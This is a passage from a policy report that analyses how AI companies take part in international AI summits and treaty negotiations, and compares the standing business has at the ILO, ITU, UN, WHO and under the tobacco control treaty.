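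Okolo and Raji describe how hard it is to join this group. Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access, and they cite a projection that the cost of training a leading model will reach $1 billion by 2027. If membership depends on national AI capability, most African governments cannot qualify by making better policy. The 16 potential Track 1 members that Velasco and colleagues list include none from Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all took part in the Bletchley process.

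Velasco and colleagues anticipate the complaint that a small group of rich countries would decide for everyone else. They answer that small groups reach agreement more easily, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that cover the wider issues. The first argument is persuasive for a technical agreement on testing. The second is weaker, because the leading companies would be in Track 1 and the memo recommends concentrating political declarations there too. A Kenyan minister could discuss the benefits of AI in Track 2 but would have no say in an agreement about the risks of models that Kenyans also use.

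Singh and colleagues argue that India showed the global discussion need not be defined only by frontier developers. India did change the subject of the summit, and choosing the subject is an important part of a host's power. But the four lists show that India had less effect on which foreign companies stood closest to the leaders.

A better version of the proposal would keep the small group for testing and other technical work but let any affected state join discussions of the results. It would also require companies to qualify for each subject separately, so that no company held a general seat.

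### Geneva in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists five groups of participants: governments, international organisations, the private sector, academia and civil society. The theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", is broad enough to justify inviting almost any AI company.

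In August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the Geneva summit project, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists attracting high-ranking participants from Switzerland and abroad among her duties, so she will probably have considerable influence over which executives come. Neither the plans nor the duties that ICTjournal describes include a criterion for choosing companies.

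Switzerland has barred sponsors from influencing the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results, ICTjournal reports. No earlier host is known to have announced such a rule. It matters because the Swiss Federal Council initially expected sponsorship and other outside contributions to help pay for the event. By August 2026 the government put the cost of organising it at almost 6 million francs. As reported, the rule does not cover the guest list or speaking slots, so a sponsor could follow it and still receive a seat at a dinner with ministers.

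Businesses can already be involved in the preparations through the association digitalswitzerland, whose members include many companies. It is an official partner of the summit and is organising a large side event. Its members can take part in the summit week this way, but the partnership does not guarantee them a place in the leaders' meetings.

At the Global Dialogue in July, the Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process in AI governance, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026), based on a consultation in Switzerland, makes a more practical proposal for multilingual preparatory groups with participants from other countries, and for earlier events across regions and sectors. Small companies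 could contribute to such groups without sending anyone to Geneva in June. As the Paris working groups showed, however, this might not affect who is invited to the main summit.

The United Arab Emirates is due to host the summit in 2028. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, said in New Delhi that his country looked forward to working with the Emirates, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Switzerland had prepared its own bid in close collaboration with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Successive hosts are therefore already cooperating informally, much as Velasco and colleagues recommended. Velasco and colleagues also proposed giving hosts two years' notice and choosing them by a vote among competing bids. The Emirates had the two years' notice, but there was no vote.

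The United Arab Emirates has not announced how it will choose companies. Its two obvious national champions, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42, were both on the Seoul list. The state backs the institute, and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. Microsoft, one of the six American companies on every list so far, invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, so an invitation to G42 would also suit Microsoft.

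## Does having companies in the room change what is agreed?

Some results of the AI summits would not exist without companies, because they are promises made by the companies themselves. It is much harder to show that companies changed what governments agreed among themselves. No summit host seems to have published successive drafts of a declaration with a record of who commented on them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company got a sentence added or removed.

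Supporters and critics of the summits describe five ways in which companies might affect the results. Each would leave different evidence.

| Claim | What would show it | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Companies supply knowledge that governments lack | An agreed text with content that came from a company | Stands for the Seoul commitments; untested for governments' declarations |
| Companies make promises that only they can keep | Companies doing something after a summit that they had not done before | Stands, although many signatories did not follow through |
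| Companies steer the agenda | A host adopting a subject that companies had proposed, or dropping one they disliked | Good evidence for the origins of the first summit; little for the later turn to investment |
| Pledges replace rules | A government dropping planned rules and relying on pledges | Fails as a general claim; plausible as a cause of delay |
| Companies and hosts lend each other prestige | Each side using the other's presence to promote itself | Stands as a description; no evidence that it changed a text |

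### Knowledge and promises

Velasco and colleagues argue that attention from heads of government led AI companies to give safety a higher priority and strengthened their safety teams. They also credit the regular meetings with turning early discussions into firm commitments. They offer no measurements for the claim about safety teams, and they drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, who had reason to believe that the summits had worked.

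The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul are a better test. METR found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before the summit, and the other nine companies published theirs afterwards. The Paris summit deadline seems to have mattered, since Meta and Microsoft both published their frameworks in the week before it opened.

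Some of these companies might have written a framework anyway, because the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from August 2025. But that requirement took effect six months after the summit deadline, and it gave a Korean company such as Naver less reason to act. The summit promise was not enough to make the other eight signatories, which had agreed to the same text, publish a framework by the time of METR's last count.

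California later required these frameworks by law, so governments had another way to obtain them. But the British government had no power to demand them in 2024, and no legislature could easily have bound companies from six countries, including China, by February 2025.

The companies' text at Seoul was also firmer than the governments'. Companies promised to hold back a model if they could not make its risks acceptable, while ministers promised only to develop proposals on risk thresholds. This counts against the idea that involving companies always weakens a text. Still, the comparison is uneven, because the companies were making promises about their own products and would have agreed only to terms they could accept. The governments' texts were not free of company influence either, since company representatives could talk to delegations before and during the summit. In New Delhi, neither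 the companies nor the governments promised to hold back a dangerous model, so the same comparison is of little use there.

The Seoul commitments are also the best evidence that companies supply useful knowledge. Their text drew on frameworks that three developers had already tried, so officials could ask the other companies for something known to be feasible. No one has shown a similar link for the governments' declarations. What governments learn from companies can also make them more inclined to regulate. The Dutch minister Alexandra van Huffelen, for example, left the Bletchley Park roundtables convinced that governments should do so quickly.

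### The capture argument and its numbers

Critics of the summits argue that companies have gained too much control over them. Most of the numbers behind this argument come from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group that mapped the New Delhi programme. Its founding director reported the results in *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026), the day before the summit opened.

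The mapping covered 793 public events. National and state government bodies helped to organise about 40 percent of them, and multinational corporations and industry associations another 35 percent. If no event is counted in both groups, business helped to organise roughly 280 events, and about 200 had only other organisers. The business category includes start-ups and chambers of commerce as well as the largest technology companies.

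Gupta also reported, from a rough keyword analysis, that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "infrastructure" appeared throughout the agenda, while "human rights", "surveillance" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries. The article includes no word counts or explanation of how the group classified events with several organisers.

These figures support the complaint that business had a large share of the programme. But government bodies had a larger share, which is at least as consistent with control by the host as with capture by industry. Governments negotiated their declaration outside these events, so the count does not show whether companies influenced it. Without a similar count for the earlier summits, nobody can tell whether the business share had grown.

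Other critics rely on the same mapping. Sinha (2026) cites it in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, and Alanoca and Okolo (2026) cite Sinha in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* The three articles therefore share one set of figures on New Delhi.

Alanoca and Okolo, writing for Brookings, say that the summit's only all-women panel was the last session on the last day, in a distant room, and that one of its speakers criticised the exclusion of civil society from the main discussions. They also say that almost half of the speakers at the ITU's AI for Good summit in 2025 came from technology companies.

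At New Delhi, the journalist Karen Hao warned that companies were gaining control over how people talk about AI. Alanoca and Okolo develop the point. A government may call its AI "sovereign", for example, while running public services on a company's system that it cannot audit. If diplomats adopt companies' definitions, a declaration could favour industry without any company asking for a particular clause. This is plausible, but testing it would require tracing words from company papers into the governments' texts, which none of these critics has done for the summits.

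The AI Now Institute campaigns against concentrated power in the technology industry. In an essay published a month before the New Delhi summit, it complained that organisers consistently reserved the second day of each summit for closed talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society. The institute based the essay on official materials and public debate, and gave no figures.

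Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society groups to speak but still exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. Yet the Global Network Initiative, where Hickok is managing director, reported that it had contributed to two of India's expert engagement groups and that this had helped shape outcomes including the companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. The Initiative has reason to emphasise its own successes, but if its account is right, at least one group from outside government influenced a text that the companies signed.

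The Indian government may have shaped that text more than the companies did. The day before the minister announced the commitments, Sinha wrote that the government had used the summit to ask large technology companies to voluntarily share data on AI use and improve their models across languages. These became the two promises in the commitments. Sinha's account suggests that the government chose the subjects, though it does not show who drafted the wording.

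The critics have shown that companies had much better access than civil society to the leaders in New Delhi, but not that companies used it to change what the governments agreed.

### Why the summits turned from safety to investment

The change in the summits' subject is limited evidence that companies captured them. In 2023 leaders and companies discussed safety testing, and by 2026 they were announcing data centres. But the same six American companies, including Google and OpenAI, were close to the leaders on both occasions. If they were in the room throughout, their presence alone cannot explain why the agenda changed. Their interests may have changed, or the many other companies that joined later may have mattered more.

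The clearest case of companies influencing an agenda predates the first summit. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discussed existential risk with Rishi Sunak in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one the following month. A House of Lords committee had already proposed in 2018 that a global summit on the ethical use of AI be held in London by the end of 2019, but Sunak's choice of subject was closer to what the chief executives had raised.

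In that case, company influence seems to have increased attention to severe risks. The AI Now Institute also criticises this emphasis, because commitments about future dangers barely cover labour, competition or children's safety online. The capture argument can therefore explain both a summit about safety and a summit about investment, so it needs other evidence, such as letters or minutes showing that companies asked for the change.

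The hosts' own priorities fit the timing better. South Korea added innovation and inclusion to the agenda in May 2024. Before its summit began, France had planned separate tracks on subjects such as the future of work, innovation and culture, and Velasco and colleagues were already warning that a wider scope could bring in many more technology companies and make the few developers of advanced AI less central. In that sequence, the additional companies come because the host has already broadened the agenda.

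France and India both had economic reasons to do this. Sinha argues that they treated their summits as trade events, mainly to attract private investment in domestic AI projects. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) notes that India was also worried that automation would threaten its technology and outsourcing industries, and that it wanted to display AI models built on Indian data and run on an Indian cloud.

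Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. The change of government came too late to explain the French programme, but it helps to explain what happened once delegates arrived. Alanoca and Okolo, although they criticise companies, say that deregulation and "anti-safety narratives" in the first months of the Trump administration defined the summit. India wanted American support, so the administration's hostility to global governance may also have encouraged India to describe its initiatives as voluntary.

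Chatham House offers two other explanations for the summits' modest results: New Delhi had too many participants and agendas, and a global agreement cannot start without the United States and China, whose developers are racing each other. Both problems would remain even if hosts stopped inviting companies. The argument about size fits the Seoul summit, which was much smaller and mostly online and produced the most demanding promises.

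Companies still have some influence under all of these explanations. A government that wants data centres has a reason to please the companies that build them, even if those companies never attend another summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that fear of losing investment, particularly from the United States, may have delayed AI legislation in Britain. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke of using "statecraft" with companies that spent more on innovation than the British state.

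The American government does not always do what its AI companies want. Daugirdas cites the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company limited how the military could use its AI. The Trump administration was willing to harm a leading developer to make the point that companies do not set the rules.

### Whether pledges take the place of rules

The AI Now Institute argues that voluntary promises can create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. At its strongest, the concern is that governments accept pledges and then abandon laws they would otherwise have passed. If this were generally true, countries that attended the summits should have become less willing to regulate AI.

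Governments took different approaches to regulating AI companies. EU leaders sat with the companies at the first summit, at Bletchley Park, but the European Parliament still approved the AI Act four months later, in March 2024, with obligations for the most powerful general-purpose models. California put into law the main promise that companies made at the Seoul summit. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, President Biden ordered developers of very advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests to the US government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, so it ended because of an election, not a company pledge.

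Britain comes closest to supporting the claim, but its reluctance to regulate began before the summits. The government had adopted a "pro-innovation" approach by 2022. In March 2023, eight months before the Bletchley Park summit, it said it was too early for specific rules on foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. Britain moved slightly towards regulation after the summit. In February 2024 ministers accepted that every country would eventually want some binding requirements, and Labour won that year's election after promising binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models.

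Britain's new government then delayed the legislation. A narrower version of the argument is plausible here, because ministers can cite existing pledges when a member of Parliament asks what they are doing about a company. British ministers did this when members asked about Google's late safety report. Their public answers don't show whether they would have legislated sooner without the Seoul commitments, but cabinet papers or officials' recollections might.

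India had also chosen a light approach before its February 2026 summit, so company promises made there could not have caused that decision. Its AI governance guidelines had already asked regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes", according to the AI Now Institute.

Private standards can also lead to more public control. Daugirdas cites the International Accounting Standards Board, which professional associations from ten countries founded. By 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its financial reporting standards. As more governments gave these standards legal force, more critics objected that the board lacked non-commercial members, and the organisation eventually accepted oversight by a state-controlled monitoring board. The route from company frameworks to Californian law is similar, though much shorter.

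Weak follow-up is also common when governments make the promises, so removing companies from a summit would not solve the problem. Under India's presidency in 2023, the G20, a group of large economies, adopted a framework for digital public infrastructure that included commitments on human rights and transparency. Gupta complains that India, in the same period, enacted a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies and weakens the right to information.

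### What each side gains in prestige

The AI Now Institute says chief executives have turned the summits into "frenzied media events" while ignoring other global forums on AI. This gives a host that wants publicity a strong incentive to accommodate them.

Hosts clearly use the attention. Chatham House reported that visitors to New Delhi passed a poster of Narendra Modi every few hundred metres. According to the AI Now Institute, France made public-interest AI an important theme in Paris, but news coverage focused mostly on Emmanuel Macron's enthusiasm for French AI companies.

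Companies also gain status from appearing with heads of government. Gupta argues that the New Delhi format gave multinational corporations "parity with sovereign governments", because company heads had their own roundtable while labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing similar. "Parity" is an exaggeration, since no company could negotiate or endorse the governments' declaration, but the comparison with other non-state groups is fair.

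No one fully controls the benefits. Alanoca and Okolo remember the famous photograph with Modi mainly because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were supposed to join hands like everyone else but did not.

The executives' lunch with G7 leaders in June 2026 was even more exclusive. Brookings calls France's invitation unprecedented and reports that the lunch covered regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. Showing that such access affected an agreement would require evidence that leaders changed their position after the conversation, or that a host softened a clause to keep an important guest, and the critics have not produced any.

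### A treaty that states drafted behind closed doors

States kept companies out of the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but the treaty still gives governments considerable freedom in how they regulate companies.

The early work on the Council of Europe's AI treaty was fairly open. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to 2019, when European ministers asked for a study based on broad consultation. Negotiations began in 2022, and that September corporations, civil society groups and governments commented on the first draft. Statewatch published their submissions in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. ICC Sweden, a business group, summarised that month's plenary session in *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022). In its explanatory report on the treaty,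 the Council of Europe (2024) counts 68 civil society and industry representatives who took part as observers.

Observers could attend the plenaries but not the drafting meetings. *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, an article by the news site Euractiv, says the United States had asked to limit the drafting meetings to potential signatories and had succeeded by January 2023. It adds that civil society groups and private actors had to wait for the next plenary. Statewatch, citing an earlier Euractiv report, says the committee never formally approved the American proposal, but the Council's secretariat recorded it in the minutes as approved.

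In July 2023 civil society groups wrote to the committee to protest their exclusion, according to ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*. The official reason for secrecy was that governments needed to take positions without being quoted in public. Confidentiality was also normal at the Council of Europe, which in 1965 had rejected a proposal to publish its treaty-drafting papers.

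Meanwhile, the United States was trying to limit the treaty to the public sector, with support from Britain, Canada and Israel, but the EU opposed this. Euractiv reported that the United States then suggested an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover only public bodies unless a country declared that it would apply the treaty to companies too. The Council's secretariat was willing to consider the idea because it wanted many countries to join.

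The drafts changed during the closed meetings. Stoyanova shows that the first draft, published in June 2022, covered AI activities carried out by "public or private actors". Statewatch described the same draft as applying only to the public sector, but Stoyanova quotes the clause itself. Drafters removed the clause in the July 2023 version, along with several specific rights, such as the right to have a human review a decision. The committee's chair and secretariat had prepared the early drafts, so states had not agreed to the provisions that were removed.

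The argument brought the talks to a stalemate at a plenary in January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain had threatened not to sign, although these countries would most directly decide how the treaty affected many leading AI companies.

The committee settled on a compromise that March. Under Article 3, parties must apply the Council of Europe convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, each party must "address risks and impacts" in line with the convention's purpose. A party can do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies, as Norway has chosen to do, or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, the available measures include industry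 agreements that help companies regulate themselves.

The Council of Europe's AI convention obliges every party to deal with private actors but lets each government decide how. The United States therefore did not get the opt-in it wanted. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention does not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent".

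The convention shows that excluding companies from the room does not guarantee that states will regulate them strictly. Companies may still have influenced the outcome, because they had already commented on the first draft and American companies could talk to their own government. The US government may also have had its own reasons, since applying a treaty to private firms could have required Congress to pass new laws. Outsiders cannot tell which mattered most, because the positions of individual states remain secret. When Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, the secretariat refused.

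The closed meetings may have hurt civil society more than they hurt industry. A company with a good relationship with a trade ministry can still make its case there, while a small human rights group may have only its observer status.

### Research on business access

Scholars have studied non-state access to international organisations for decades, but they know more about who gets access than about what happens afterwards. Jonas Tallberg, Thomas Sommerer and Theresa Squatrito compared the formal access rules of 50 organisations between 1950 and 2010. Daugirdas reports that the best predictor of openness was how democratic an organisation's member states were on average. Democracies are used to dealing with independent groups, whereas authoritarian governments worry that domestic opponents will find allies abroad.

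Tallberg and colleagues' finding explains why outside groups gain access, but not what they achieve with it. It applies only loosely to the AI summits, because they have no permanent membership or access rules. It also groups corporations with charities and scientists, whereas Daugirdas warns that authoritarian governments may object less to businesses than to civil society. China introduced laws in 2018 to encourage companies to join international standards bodies, and by 2021 it held more than 30 percent of the leadership positions in the ITU's technical committees.

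The law professor Melissa Durkee studies the rules and routes that businesses use to lobby international bodies. Daugirdas draws on this work to list the roles private actors play, as funders, accredited observers, consultants and representatives of member states. Durkee has also described how companies work through trade associations and front groups when accreditation rules favour non-profit organisations. This legal research identifies channels of influence but does not measure how much influence companies gain through them. It applies well to the UN, where trade associations spoke for technology companies in consultations on the Global Dialogue. It applies less well to the summits, because hosts invite companies under their own names.

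Li comes closest to testing influence over AI governance itself, in a 2025 study of Google. Li uses process tracing, a method in which a researcher reconstructs the events in one case and checks whether each step that a theory predicts actually happened. Li identifies three ways in which Google affected results:

- It used its expertise to get its view of what is technically feasible into formal regulations and standards.
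- It developed ways of regulating itself that then spread through multilateral forums.
- It influenced how officials understood the problems they were trying to solve.

The second finding closely resembles what happened at Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to follow practices that came from a few developers. But Li chose Google as a critical case, and it has far more researchers, money and government contacts than a company such as Cohere or Sarvam, so this one case cannot show how much influence a typical participant has. Much of the influence Li describes also comes from years of technical work and contact with officials, which a seat at a two-day summit would not provide.

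In the conference presentation *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance*, McNeil argues that large technology companies use the language of rights and the rule of law while resisting binding regulation. McNeil points to Google's model cards as an example of a company tool that enters discussions of transparency. But McNeil asks how companies co-opt this language, which assumes from the start that they do. The argument is a useful guide to what researchers could look for in summit texts, but it is weak evidence that companies changed them.

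A host could fairly easily provide better evidence. The Council of Europe published four drafts of its convention during the negotiations, which allowed Stoyanova to date the removal of the clause on private actors to July 2023. Switzerland could also publish drafts of any declaration for the Geneva summit, with companies' written comments beside each draft.

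## What standing do other international bodies give business, and what is proposed for AI?

The AI summits have no written rules on the standing of companies, but several older international bodies do. Their arrangements range from a vote for employers to a treaty clause that keeps an industry away from policymaking.

### Employers' votes at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, lets business vote on the text of treaties. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference. Under Article 4 of the ILO constitution, delegates vote individually, so an employers' delegate can vote against the government that sent them.

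Adopting a convention takes two-thirds of the votes. Governments have only half, so they need support from employers or workers. Employers have about a quarter, which is too few to block a convention that everyone else supports. In 1996 most employers abstained on a convention about home work, and the conference adopted it anyway.

No company can claim one of these seats. The ILO constitution requires governments to choose the employers' delegate in agreement with the organisations "most representative of employers" in their country. In practice this usually means a national employers' federation. The conference can refuse to admit a delegate, by a two-thirds vote, if it finds that the government broke the nomination rules. Being represented places no duties on companies, because a convention binds only the states that ratify it.

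Under the ILO's system, a single American delegate would vote on behalf of OpenAI, Meta and the thousands of businesses that buy their models. The ILO also balances each employers' delegate with one for workers. AI governance has no equally obvious counterpart to the developers, because users, workers and people harmed by AI systems have no common organisation. A forum that copied only the employers' delegates would give business a vote without the balance that makes it acceptable at the ILO.

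### Paid membership of the International Telecommunication Union

A company can join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), normally with its home government's approval. It becomes a member of one or more of the ITU's three sectors, which deal with radio, technical standards and development. Article 3 of the ITU constitution entitles sector members to "participate fully" in their sector's work. They can chair meetings and help adopt the ITU's technical standards, called Recommendations, and its Questions, which set out what study groups will investigate.

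Only states can vote at the ITU, as its *Resolution 145* confirms. Sector members can still help adopt standards, because the study groups settle most technical ones by consensus. Standards with regulatory or policy implications go through a separate procedure that requires states' approval. Either way, a Recommendation is voluntary until a country writes it into law.

In return, sector members must help pay the ITU's expenses. A company can leave with six months' notice, and its home state can end the membership on the same terms. The ITU can also suspend and eventually exclude members that do not pay. These rules include no standards for a company's conduct, so a company with a poor safety record can stay as long as it pays and its government does not object.

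This would suit developers that want to help write methods for testing models or a common format for reporting incidents. Engineers could draft the technical parts, and governments could decide how much risk to accept. The weakness is that ITU rules let a company's home state keep it out of the organisation. The US government, which has already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, could use them to exclude the company.

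### The chamber of commerce at the General Assembly

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly made the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) an observer, the first business organisation to receive this status. The Assembly normally reserves it for states and intergovernmental organisations. The ICC can attend and speak at the Assembly's meetings but cannot vote. The resolution gave the ICC no duties and included no procedure for removing it as an observer, although the Assembly could do so with another resolution.

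Most business associations at the UN instead have consultative status with the Economic and Social Council under Article 71 of the Charter. Council resolution 1996/31 requires an organisation with this status to have a representative structure, answer to its members and get most of its basic funding from them. A trade association can meet these conditions, but a company funded by sales to customers generally cannot.

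Associations with the highest grade of consultative status can propose agenda items, speak, and circulate statements of up to 2,000 words. They must report on their work every four years. The Council can suspend or withdraw the status if an organisation takes money from crime, contributes nothing useful for three years, or acts against the principles of the Charter. The last ground includes politically motivated acts against member states, so a government can also use it to threaten its critics.

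An AI developer would have to go through an existing association, such as the ICC, or form a new one with other companies and apply that way. A body like the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could apply. The states that screen applications would probably question whether a few American companies represent anyone but themselves.

### Disclosure at the World Health Organization

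The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors in 2016. Daugirdas explains that developing countries saw it as a chance to take back control of global health policy from companies, corporate foundations and the non-governmental organisations they control.

The framework covers almost any dealings with outsiders, including donations, consultations and joint technical work. Before working with an organisation, WHO staff must investigate who it is and assess the risks. The organisation supplies information about its governance and funding, much of which appears in a public register. WHO treats a charity or research institute that is not independent of a company as part of the private sector, which makes it harder for a company to participate through a front group.

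Individual companies can contribute evidence or money to the World Health Organization (WHO), but they cannot enter "official relations", the status that allows an organisation to attend meetings of WHO's governing bodies and speak when the chair invites it. International business associations can enter official relations if they agree a three-year plan of joint work with WHO. The WHO Executive Board reviews each relationship every three years and can end it. WHO can also end any engagement with an organisation that gives false information, exploits WHO's name for advertising or tries to exert undue influence. It refuses to deal with the tobacco and arms industries.

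Under rules like the WHO framework, Google DeepMind would have to disclose its interests before the UN worked with it on AI, and a research institute that depended on OpenAI's money could not present itself as independent. Tucker and colleagues wanted something similar from the UN's Scientific Panel, but for its individual members. Governments would learn much more about a company's interests than about its models from such a framework, because due diligence on a partner does not test whether its models are safe.

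### Keeping the tobacco industry out

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Under guidelines the parties adopted in 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and then openly. Governments should also keep industry employees off their delegations to treaty meetings, refuse partnerships with the industry, and reject voluntary codes it offers in place of law.

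Under the guidelines, governments should also make tobacco companies disclose information about matters such as production and lobbying, so the companies have duties even though they have no seat. A company cannot regain a seat through good conduct.

Applying this rule to AI would remove company employees from the Scientific Panel and end the leaders' sessions as they now exist. It would also bar governments from accepting anything like the Seoul commitments as a substitute for legislation. But the guidelines rest on the view that tobacco companies' interests conflict irreconcilably with public health, and it is hard to say the same of companies whose products governments use in hospitals and schools. Officials also need a developer's cooperation or a legal power to test an unreleased model, whereas they can buy cigarettes and test them.

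Parts of the tobacco rule would work for AI even if companies were not excluded. Governments could publish a record of every meeting with an AI developer and agree never to treat a pledge as a reason to drop a law.

| Arrangement | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties | How status ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO employers' delegate | One person per state, chosen with representative employers' organisations | Speak and vote | None for companies | The government names someone else, or the conference refuses the delegate |
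| ITU sector member | Individual companies and other organisations | Chair meetings and help adopt standards, without a vote | Share expenses | The company leaves or does not pay, or its home state ends the membership |
| General Assembly observer | The ICC, by special resolution | Attend and speak | None in the resolution | The Assembly withdraws the invitation |
| Consultative status | Associations that answer to their members | Attend, speak and circulate statements | Report every four years | The Council suspends or withdraws it |
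| WHO official relations | International business associations, among others | Attend governing bodies and speak if invited | Disclose interests and follow a work plan | The Executive Board ends the relationship |
| Tobacco treaty, Article 5.3 | No tobacco company | No part in policymaking | Disclose information to governments | The company can end its exclusion only by leaving the business |

### Why an association is a poor substitute for a developer

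In four of the six arrangements in the table, business is represented mainly through associations. This works when many members know roughly the same things. For example, any large employer can explain what a rule on night work would cost, and a federation can collect the answers. In frontier AI, only the developer may know how an unreleased model behaved in a safety test, and it has little reason to tell an association that includes its competitors. The association's representative could then speak to diplomats only in general terms.

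The developers also disagree about how AI should be regulated. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five companies. Anthropic wants a new agency that can test frontier models and block releases that risk catastrophic harm, while Meta rejects review before release. An association that included both could say very little about testing without misrepresenting one of them.

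Associations can also make business views look more varied than they are. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* warns that a forum can appear to include many perspectives when several participants are promoting the same position. A company that speaks for itself and belongs to two associations on the programme may have its position presented three times.

Still, smaller companies would lose most if forums heard only from individual developers. *Governing AI Together* (Global Network Initiative, 2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Geneva the day after the UN Global Dialogue described how start-ups rely on large technology companies for models, computing power and data. A start-up that builds its product on OpenAI's model can hardly rely on OpenAI to explain what developers owe their customers. An association at least has a procedure for agreeing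 on a position, and its members can object to that position.

BTW Media's *Private sector delegates who speak as stakeholders not principals* suggests publishing a "representation card" beside each contribution. The card would state whom the speaker works for, the speaker's financial interests, which members the position covers, how they approved it and whether any disagreed. Organisers could do this at almost no cost, and it would have helped at the Global Dialogue, where trade associations submitted comments for a large part of the industry.

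A forum can use different kinds of representation for different questions. It could ask associations about the cost of a proposed rule and ask each developer for evidence about its own models.

### Two papers from New York University

The NYU Center on International Cooperation, a research centre that works on the UN, published two papers in 2026 on what role companies should have. In the first, which is deliberately limited to a diagnosis, the Center argues that governments have the authority to make rules, but a few companies have the capability that determines what happens, and no stable arrangement connects the two. It also argues that existing frameworks rest on three false assumptions: that there is one "private sector", that regulators can see what frontier developers are doing, and that current forms of participation provide enough transparency for oversight.

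The second paper, *Tech at the Table* (Center on International Cooperation, September 2026), proposes a remedy. It draws on a survey of 32 private-sector actors about how they take part in AI governance, the different requirements they face and the difficulty of turning governance expectations into internal practice. A plurality said that stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes for their own organisations and for the public.

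That result is interesting but weak. A plurality is only the most common answer, and with three possible answers it could be as few as 12 of the 32. The paper acknowledges that the sample cannot establish what the private sector as a whole thinks. Companies that answer a survey about multilateral governance may also favor it more than those that don't. A company could also agree with accountability in general but reject a particular audit. Still, the survey is good evidence that some businesses want firmer rules, which is enough for the paper to challenge the assumption that business is uniformly opposed.

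They propose three principles for designing companies' participation:

- *Role-based participation.* A company takes part because it has a defined function. For example, a cloud provider might advise on measuring computing power without joining a discussion of children's rights.
- *Independently assessable reporting.* Companies report in a way that outsiders can check. A statement that a company "tests its models thoroughly" would fail, while a named test with a published method and result could pass.
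- *Structural accountability.* The forum defines access, information and responsibilities in advance, so that accountability does not depend on goodwill or on who happens to be hosting.

The second principle would require a big change in practice. When the World Benchmarking Alliance assessed 200 influential digital technology companies, none provided evidence of comprehensive human rights impact assessments covering their AI systems. Those that reported some assessment often disclosed little about its scope or results. Some may have done more than they published, but outsiders cannot assess unpublished work.

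The third principle leaves open the hardest question, which is who would decide that a company had failed to meet its responsibilities and then reduce its access. WHO's Executive Board can do this for organisations in official relations with WHO. The AI summits have no equivalent body, and a host country that wants a company to build a data centre there would be a poor judge of that company's conduct.

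An earlier paper by two of the same authors, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), argues that technology companies need a seat as "active stakeholders, not bystanders offering voluntary disclosure", but that governments should drive the process and own the results. Its plan for the Dialogue includes a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with thresholds for disclosure. A company's defined role could begin with supplying the information that the framework requires.

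### Access that governments can take back

Governments can withdraw whatever status companies receive. Daugirdas describes states as gatekeepers that can invite private actors in, endorse their standards and accept their money, and can later reverse any of these decisions. She argues that when private actors gain a larger role, states often respond by reasserting their authority.

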